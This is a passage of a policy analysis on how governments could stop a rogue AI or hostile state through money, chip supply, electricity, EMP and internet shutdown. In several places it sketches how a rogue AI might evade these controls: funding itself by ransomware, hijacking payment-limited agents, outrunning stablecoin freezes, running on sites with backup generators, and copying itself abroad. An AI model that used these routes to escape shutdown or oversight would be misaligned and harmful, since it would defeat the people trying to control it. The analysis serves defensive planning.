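Some of the affiliate programmes that lost their banks tried Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that this had not worked. Customers who wanted cheap pills wouldn't take the trouble to use it. Ransomware victims have a stronger motive, and criminals have collected large sums from them without a merchant account.

*Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives the official American figures for ransomware payments. It was published by FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial companies. Reported payments rose 77 per cent to about $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell to about $734 million in 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed between those two years, from 1,512 to 1,476. The figures leave out unreported payments and may include some failed attempts.

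Private estimates come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Chainalysis counted $892 million in payments for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, but expected the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identified more of the gangs' addresses. The apparent fall in 2025 may therefore not be real.

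It is also unclear how many victims pay. Chainalysis put the share at a record low of 28 per cent in 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) also reports a record low, for the second quarter of 2026, among the clients it helps respond to extortion. But in *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, 48 per cent of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data, close to the average of the previous four years. Victims who cannot open their files have more reason to pay than those who face only a threat to publish them, which may explain part of the gap.

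FinCEN links the fall in ransomware payments in 2024 to police operations against two gangs, LockBit and ALPHV/BlackCat. Chainalysis also mentions companies that recover better from attacks and regulators who discourage them from paying. None of these sources attributes the fall to anyone blocking Bitcoin. Although a state cannot control the currency, it can influence a hospital or manufacturer that is about to pay.

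FinCEN's breakdown by currency is consistent with this. Of the payments whose currency it could identify, 3,489 were in Bitcoin and 55 in Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Only one, for $125,000, was in the stablecoin Tether. Criminals may avoid stablecoins because an issuer can freeze them, but victims may also find Bitcoin easier to buy. Bitcoin's records are public, and FinCEN found that the gangs continued to launder their proceeds through exchanges, which are run by companies that a state can deal with.

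An AI that turned to extortion would need only a few victims to pay. The median ransom in FinCEN's 2024 data was about $155,000, enough to rent the sixteen chips for more than four months. Even if total ransom payments fell by 90 per cent, one small, careful system could still collect all the money it needed.

### Freezing stablecoins

The issuers of the two largest stablecoins, Tether and Circle, can block an address through the program that runs the coin. The owner then keeps the coins but can't move them, even if they aren't held by a bank or exchange. No bank could freeze Bitcoin in this way. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) records Tether's largest freeze, in January 2026, which blocked $182 million in addresses linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

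Estimates of the total frozen vary. *StableAML* (2026) cites research by Griffin and colleagues that puts it at more than $4 billion in Tether's USDT and more than $1 billion in Circle's USDC. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) gives just over $1.5 billion, but it counts only the balances of about 2,100 addresses immediately before they were frozen. Many of those addresses were empty or nearly empty by then. A freeze stops only the money still there, and an AI that watched its accounts continuously could probably move funds faster than most criminals do.

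The amounts frozen look small compared with the amount laundered. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion that year, according to Chainalysis figures in Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). Even the higher estimate of frozen coins, which covers several years, is only about 6 per cent of the amount laundered in 2025.

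The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires issuers of stablecoins meant for payments to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) their coins, or to prevent their transfer. The act takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. A court can issue such an order, and so can a federal agency with the necessary legal authority. The order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and must be open to review or appeal.

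The Act also affects foreign issuers. Exchanges and similar companies may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer is able and willing to obey these orders. This works like the November rule on AI chips in foreign data centres, since an issuer outside American jurisdiction must cooperate if it wants American customers.

Congress exempted direct transfers between two individuals for lawful purposes, and wallets that people control themselves, from the restrictions on who may offer stablecoins. People who write or run a blockchain's software don't count as service providers. According to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet on the bill, issuers must identify their account holders, but coins can later pass to people who have never had an account with the issuer. The owner of an address may therefore be unknown. An order can still freeze the address, provided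 somebody has linked it to the attack.

### Payment systems built for AI agents

Until recently, an agent that needed to buy something usually had to use a person's card details. Visa and Mastercard both announced alternatives in April 2025. The user's bank and the card network give the agent a token, a substitute for the card number, and the user can limit what the agent may spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, adds a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. A seller can check this record, and a bank can examine it in a dispute.

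These systems identify the agent and tie it to a person or company that has already passed a bank's checks. The user can withdraw the agent's permission, and the bank or the network can cancel the token. Suppose a company gives an agent a token with a limit of $500 a month for software, and the agent starts renting servers for its own purposes. Even if nobody noticed, it could spend at most $500 a month. Cancelling the token would leave the company's other cards working, so the bank could act on weaker evidence than it would need to close the whole account.

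Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, took a different approach with x402, a protocol it introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a website, the website sends back a price, and the program pays, typically in a stablecoin, without opening an account. The seller needs to know only that the money has arrived. If a company provides the agent's wallet, that company may know who the customer is and can close the wallet. If the agent itself holds the wallet's keys, the stablecoin's issuer may be the only party that can stop the agent from paying.

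A rogue AI would have good reason to prefer the second kind of system, because it has no user to vouch for it. It might also take over an agent that has a user. The bank would then see an approved agent making purchases within its limits, while the rogue AI spent an innocent company's money. A low limit keeps the loss from any one agent small, but an AI that controlled a hundred agents with $500 each could still pay for the sixteen chips.

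### How the five conditions apply

| Condition | Ordinary banking | Stablecoins | Decentralised currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent depends on it | Often, since most large sellers want ordinary money | Partly, because it can use other currencies | Partly, for the same reason |
| Few parties supply it | Yes for card networks, and for banks that accept risky sellers | Yes, with two leading issuers | No, the currency has no issuer |
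| The state can reach them | Mostly, but less so with banks in a rival state | Mostly, including foreign issuers that want American customers | Only the exchanges and the people who pay |
| The opponent is found in time | Likely if it sells to the public, uncertain if it only buys | Often not, as the empty addresses suggest | Public records help, but tracing can take longer than spending |
| The defender can bear the cost | Yes for single accounts, no for cutting off a large bank | Yes for single addresses | Yes for single exchange accounts, doubtful for a general ban |

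Ordinary banking meets the most conditions, while a decentralised currency such as Bitcoin does not meet the second at all. The opponent can choose between them, so strict control of banks may only push it towards decentralised currencies. If it uses ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, it can make the money harder to follow with software such as Tornado Cash, which kept running after the Treasury sanctioned it.

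Sellers can limit an opponent's options by choosing which forms of payment to accept. If a cloud provider accepts only cards and bank transfers, an AI with a million dollars in Bitcoin has to find an exchange, a middleman or a different provider before it can rent anything. A government could require providers of AI chips to accept payment only from accounts whose owners a bank has identified. Honest customers would lose little, since most of them already pay that way. The rule would not stop a criminal who used a front company, and it would not apply to a provider in a country that declined to adopt it in order to attract customers.

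## Control over chip supply

Even an opponent with plenty of money needs someone to sell it AI chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments have power over nearly all of those companies, so chips are closer to being a true chokepoint than servers or money are. But a ban on sales only stops an opponent from getting more chips and doesn't affect the ones it already has.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

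A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Chip factories buy other tools from a handful of companies, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A company like Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the largest foundry and makes Nvidia's H200, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging company joins the processor and the memory into one unit, which another company builds into a data-centre server.

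| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with more than 85% of the AI chip market | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for most leading AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for nearly all of it | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few specialists | Mainly Taiwan |
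| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with about 71% of the world's AI computing power | United States |

The Nvidia figure comes from Fishman. The data centre figure is for the end of 2025 and comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

The United States has direct authority over only some of these steps. It reaches the others through foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to goods that companies abroad make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories use American tools, so the US government can forbid TSMC to supply a Chinese customer. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that BIS added two more of these rules in December 2024, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to Morrison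 Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Most governments have neither a company at one of these steps nor a law like this. If the agency in the example belongs to such a government, it can only ask the US, Dutch or Taiwanese government for help.

### How a licence works

An export control makes it illegal to send a listed product to certain countries or customers without a licence. Depending on the policy, officials refuse nearly every application or judge each one separately. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but the government lifted the restriction in July.

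BIS also controls chips before they leave the factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule issued that January, makes foundries and packaging companies presume an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world, unless BIS recognises its designer as "approved" or "authorized". Designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so a rule aimed mainly at China can also disrupt companies in a friendly country.

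The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American-owned and pre-approved buyers. BIS considered chips sent to the first five unusually likely to be diverted.

### The H200 and the bills in Congress

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times within a year. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS began to judge applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they faced a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the country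 on their way to China.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

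The Chinese government had held up more H200s than the American government had. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. It wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but 600,000 of them would still add a lot to China's computing power.

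In early December 2026 the United States had no chip-security law, though it was close to passing one. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against renting chips remotely. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad.

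### Checking where a chip is

A licence applies to a stated buyer and place, but the buyer can resell a chip after it arrives. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three kinds of check that the Chip Security Act would allow: inspections of data centres, signed statements from companies, and signals from the chips.

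A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. If a server in Singapore messages a chip supposed to be in Malaysia, and a reply that only that chip could have produced comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away (300 × 5 ÷ 2), because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. That rules out mainland China, which is much farther from Singapore. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network can also cause delay. If no reply comes, the seller learns that something may be wrong but not where the chip is.

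In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which shows what chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the world's total, which had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute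 hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that even perfect tracking would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. A government could then disable a chip after its sale by refusing to renew the licence. But the law would probably have little effect on chips already sold without this feature, and foreign buyers would have the same reason to look for alternatives as Europe had when it built Galileo.

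### How many chips reach China anyway

Researchers usually measure smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines a chip's value in this unit as its top speed on a common type of calculation divided by the H100's.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

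Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first method added up chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by how much each might sell. The middle estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China depend most on how much smuggling went undetected. The known allegations cover about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China, and investigators and reporters detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be 175,000. It would be 560,000 if they detected 25 per cent, and 1.4 million if they detected 10 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI chose 25 per cent as its middle value, basing this partly on research on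 tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of the evidence came from 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also used CNAS's method for the black market, so an error in that method could affect all three estimates.

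Customs records are a better check because they come from governments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

The largest prosecution involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. These allegations are unproven, and they account for half of the 280,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the rest comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says that it obeys export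 law.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, the controls still kept many chips out of China. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about as much rated computing power as all the chips smugglers brought in through 2025.

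### New chips and installed chips

An opponent that gets no more chips keeps its computing power but loses its share of the world's total. If the total grows by a factor of g each year, then:

share after t years = starting share ÷ gᵗ

Suppose the opponent has 1 per cent of the world's AI chips when a ban stops it from getting more, and the world total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Its share falls to 0.4 per cent after one year and 0.16 per cent after two. Suppose also that each year better algorithms triple the work the same chips can do. If the opponent can use those algorithms, its old chips do nine times as much work after two years, so it is more dangerous than when the ban began, even though it has fallen far behind everyone else.

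Current estimates of growth are close to the one in the illustration. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the opponent's share would fall to 0.38 per cent after one year and 0.15 per cent after two. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. At that rate, the opponent's share of this capacity would fall to 0.22 per cent and then 0.05 per cent. The growth rate can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

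The threefold improvement in algorithms is only an assumption. A related measure, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance, fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Some of that fall came from better chips, which an opponent under a ban wouldn't have, but it suggests that new software can get much more out of old chips.

A rival cut off from new chips could keep improving its models even as it fell further behind the leaders. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a rival needs three months to train a model as good as today's best. If that growth continued, after two years without new chips the rival would need 25 times as long, or more than six years, for a training run as large as the leaders'. But if algorithms had become nine times as efficient by then,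 it could train a model as good as today's best in about ten days.

A complete cut-off is also unlikely. If the opponent still gets some fraction f of all new computing power, its share changes each year as follows:

new share = [old share + f × (g − 1)] ÷ g

About 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China. Suppose China also holds 10 per cent of the world total, and that the total grows 2.6 times a year. If China gets 5 per cent of the world's new computing power, through its own factories and smuggling, its share of the total falls to 6.9 per cent after one year and 5.7 after two, and never drops below 5. If it gets none, its share falls to 3.8 per cent after one year and 1.5 after two. Over several years, how much new computing power an opponent can still get matters more than how much it had at the start.

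Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, will determine much of the country's supply of AI computing power. It has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of that power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Controls on memory may therefore limit China more than controls on finished chips do.

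A sales ban does not stop buyers from using equipment they already own, but chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, which governments can also restrict. An early version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version agreed in December would only require them to get American permission. If officials refused it, Chinese factories might make fewer chips with their existing machines.

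### The cost of cutting off supply

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, since other customers were already waiting for its chips. The controls therefore cost Nvidia little while the shortage lasts. ASML is less protected, because it expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. China's government has promised countermeasures without saying what they would be.

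Critics also argue that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. But in 2026 Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, so Huawei would probably have had much of that protection anyway. Huawei's output is also low, so any benefit to it will take years to show, though by then the controls might have become much less effective.

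### Which opponents need new chips

Controls on chip supply hardly affect a criminal gang. The sixteen H100s in the cloud example are about one millionth of the world's computing power. In one smuggling case that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, enough for 111 opponents with sixteen each. A rogue AI that hijacks machines doesn't need to buy chips, and every chip sold to an honest company is another it might take over.

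Controls on chip supply work slowly against a rival state. Weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and the day they start running in a data centre, so the rival's computing power may keep growing for a while after sales stop. An export ban also does not immediately reduce the computing power the rival already has, which is enough to do a great deal of harm. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the lower of which includes computing rented abroad. At thirteen chips per copy, 2.7 million H100s could run about 200,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once.

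Controls on chip sales can make a large difference over several years, because a rival needs thousands of the newest chips in one place to train the best models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government that wants its rival to have less computing power in 2029 has to restrict sales now, before it knows whether the rival will use its AI to attack.

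## Electricity, physical force and shutdown of the internet

Cutting the power immediately stops even chips that an export ban can't reach, but a state has to know where they are. At a known site, force can be quick, cheap and reversible. A state that doesn't know where the AI is running can only disable electronics or communications across whole countries, which would do enormous damage and might not stop the AI.

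### Switching off a known site

The company that runs a data centre can switch off a single server, a room or the whole building. The electricity utility can disconnect the site from outside, and police with the right warrant can enter and shut down the machines. Switching off only the server used by a particular customer usually requires the operator's help, because only the operator knows which machine is serving which customer.

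If each H100 chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the sixteen chips in the cloud example would draw about 22 kilowatts. Disconnecting a 75-megawatt data centre that housed them would stop them, but they would account for only 0.03 per cent of the power lost. The other customers might include a hospital, as in the example of the two domestic servers.

Cutting off a whole site makes more sense when the opponent occupies most of it. Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site of that size would be hard to overlook, and a single power cut there could stop hundreds of thousands of chips.

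The direct cost is fairly small for a government facing a serious attack. On the same assumption about power per chip, a 75-megawatt site could run about 53,600 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the owner would lose about $3.9 million a day.

A power cut also leaves the stored files intact, so the owner of a building cut off by mistake can restart the computers and claim compensation. If the building did house the AI, officials have to secure the disks before the power returns, or the AI may start again.

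### What Texas can disconnect

The governor of Texas signed a law in June 2025 that lets the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. The law is nicknamed the "kill switch", according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

The strictest part of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies during firm load shed, when a grid operator deliberately cuts off customers because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Before utilities connect a large user to the grid, they must arrange a way to cut the user's supply and install any necessary equipment. During an emergency, they must also consult the user if they can. The law sets no limit in minutes for any of this. It exempts certain critical industrial users and gas facilities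 and covers only users connected after 31 December 2025, so data centres already running in Texas by then can stay outside it.

Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can also have a utility order certain large users to reduce their demand or switch to their own backup generators. This applies to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, unless the state's utility commission sets a lower threshold. Either response helps the grid, but an AI at a site that switched to its generators would keep running.

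Large users can also agree in advance to reduce their demand in an emergency in return for payment. Utility Dive describes this programme as the voluntary counterpart to the compulsory cuts. ERCOT must give participants at least 24 hours' notice, so the programme would be too slow if the opposing AI needed only one night to copy the ministry's files.

All of these powers depend on a shortage of electricity, so none would apply if an AI escaped when the grid had power to spare. The Texas law therefore doesn't close the legal gap that Colgan and colleagues identified. But Texas is making utilities install the equipment and agree on procedures with their customers. If legislators later let officials disconnect a dangerous AI, much of the physical work would already be done.

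### Sites with their own power

Disconnecting a site from the grid stops an AI only if the site has no other power supply. Data centres usually have batteries that keep them running until their generators start. The Texas law requires operators of new large sites to report backup generators that can meet at least half of the site's demand. A 75-megawatt site whose generators could meet exactly half its demand could still run about 26,800 chips after the utility disconnected it. At thirteen chips per copy, that is enough for about 2,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

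After a remote disconnection, the state could stop fuel deliveries to the backup generators and wait for the fuel to run out, though this might take days. Police could shut the generators down much sooner if they could get into the building.

Some data centres get their main supply from a power station next door. In Texas, a new large user that wants to share an existing power station generally has to go through a review. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the plan after it receives all the information, and the utility commission then has another 60 days to decide. The commission can require the data centre to reduce its demand during certain events. But the review covers only power stations that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone plants by September 2025, so a developer who builds a new power station and a data centre together can avoid it.

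The state could still stop a data centre that has its own gas power station by closing the gas pipeline or taking control of the station. This would probably take longer than opening a switch at a substation, and other customers might need the same pipeline. The data centre is therefore harder for the state to switch off, even if the developer built the power station only because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity.

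### Data centres attacked in 2026

Two wars in 2026 have shown what people lose when a large data centre suddenly stops. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (one of the largest) cloud provider. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems did more damage.

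About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Payment companies, the ride-hailing platform Careem and several large Emirati banks, all bystanders, reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to discuss the claim.

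AWS builds each of its regions from several zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region can survive the loss of one. In the Emirates, the attack disabled two of the three zones. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, which took the region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones.

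AWS began advising its Bahrain customers to move after the first zone failed, and most did so before the second failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Others later restarted from backups elsewhere. The attacks destroyed the data of customers who kept it in one place, but mainly interrupted service for those with copies in another country. Such attacks would also mainly interrupt an AI that had copied itself abroad, and it could probably restart faster than a bank.

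A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. MiroHost had prepared for such an attack by reserving computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and Stokel-Walker, in *Scientific American*, reports that only about one customer in twenty was affected. Other attacks in Kyiv that month did more harm to the public. Some television channels lost their signal, and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that 100,000 households had their internet access disrupted.

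In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. One of them, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, is Russia's largest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation services. The sites also housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which export restrictions make hard for Russia to replace, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Export controls may therefore make physical damage last longer, though the long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain, according to Mint.

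The effects of a later strike on a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, are disputed. Sberbank said all its services were working as usual. EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* cites outage-monitoring websites that recorded problems at the bank and at GigaChat, its AI service. The data centre was mostly still under construction, and Yandex and other companies had outages at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the strike contributed to these problems.

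These cases are good evidence that a data centre is easy to disable once somebody knows where it is. Damage to the cooling or power distribution can stop the servers, so an attacker doesn't have to hit them directly. A government acting on its own territory needs much less force than Iran or Ukraine used, because it can send an electrician to disconnect the power. Strikes on another state's sites carry additional risks, including retaliation.

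Data centres may become harder to destroy. The United Arab Emirates is considering spreading out the buildings of a major AI project and making them underground or blast-resistant. A utility could still cut the power to such buildings, but it would have more sites to disconnect if they were spread out.

### When there is no address

Suppose the agency learns that the opponent's sixteen chips are in one of fifty data centres in a region, each using 75 megawatts. If it can't find out which one, it has to disconnect all fifty, and the owners lose about $190 million in rent a day instead of $3.9 million. A copy in another data centre would still survive.

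The extreme case is a rogue AI with copies all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by a senior scientist at the American research institute RAND, examines what the United States could do about one. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat and that there is no time for lengthy negotiations with other countries, so he considers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone. He leaves out cutting power to particular data centres because it is too local, though he thinks it may be an essential part of a wider strategy.

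In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says that people propose "wild options" for such an emergency without considering whether they would work. The article also notes that ordinary commercial models already run in several data centres at once, so shutting down one data centre may not stop even a model that nobody has stolen.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. The pulse's field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna (50,000 × 0.01), which could destroy the small components connected to it. Devices connected to long cables are more vulnerable because the cables pick up more energy.

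Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may protect them particularly well. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity. Probably no one can know how much damage a pulse would do to real data centres without setting one off.

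Covering a large country with a strong pulse would also take many warheads. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the pulse, and a higher explosion affects a larger area but more weakly. According to Vermeer, an explosion less than 100 kilometres up could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than 75 per cent of the peak field. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations.

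For the whole world, the number depends on how much land the attack has to cover:

detonations = share of land to cover × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km²

Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which needs an unknown time to recover before the next pulse can work properly. An AI with copies outside the first target area might use that time to prepare.

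A slower part of the same pulse can badly damage power lines and transformers. This might stop an AI whose chips had survived, but it would also leave the population without electricity. Vermeer argues that the attack makes sense only if it would harm the AI more than it would harm people's ability to fight it. If the AI had shielded machines or could restore itself from backups, people might destroy their own computers and communications without stopping it.

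Other governments would also see American nuclear weapons exploding above their territory. Vermeer warns that without prior agreement or a convincing explanation, this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and countries with their own nuclear weapons might respond in kind. He doubts that an electromagnetic pulse is a viable option. If officials can identify the targets, he would rather cut power to a cluster of data centres or even a whole region.

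### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would leave the AI's machines running, but is meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at the system that directs internet traffic, the system that looks up domain names, and the physical connections.

The internet consists of many separate networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's figure. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using the border gateway protocol. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their announcements simultaneously, most of the internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these providers, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably outside the United States. If the US government could force only the American ones to act, it might cut off its own country and leave the rest of the world connected. Monitoring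 systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

The naming system looks more like a chokepoint. It translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and it depends on 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations operate the root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore considers the naming system a more practical target than the routing system, although taking control of all twelve operators at once would still be extremely difficult.

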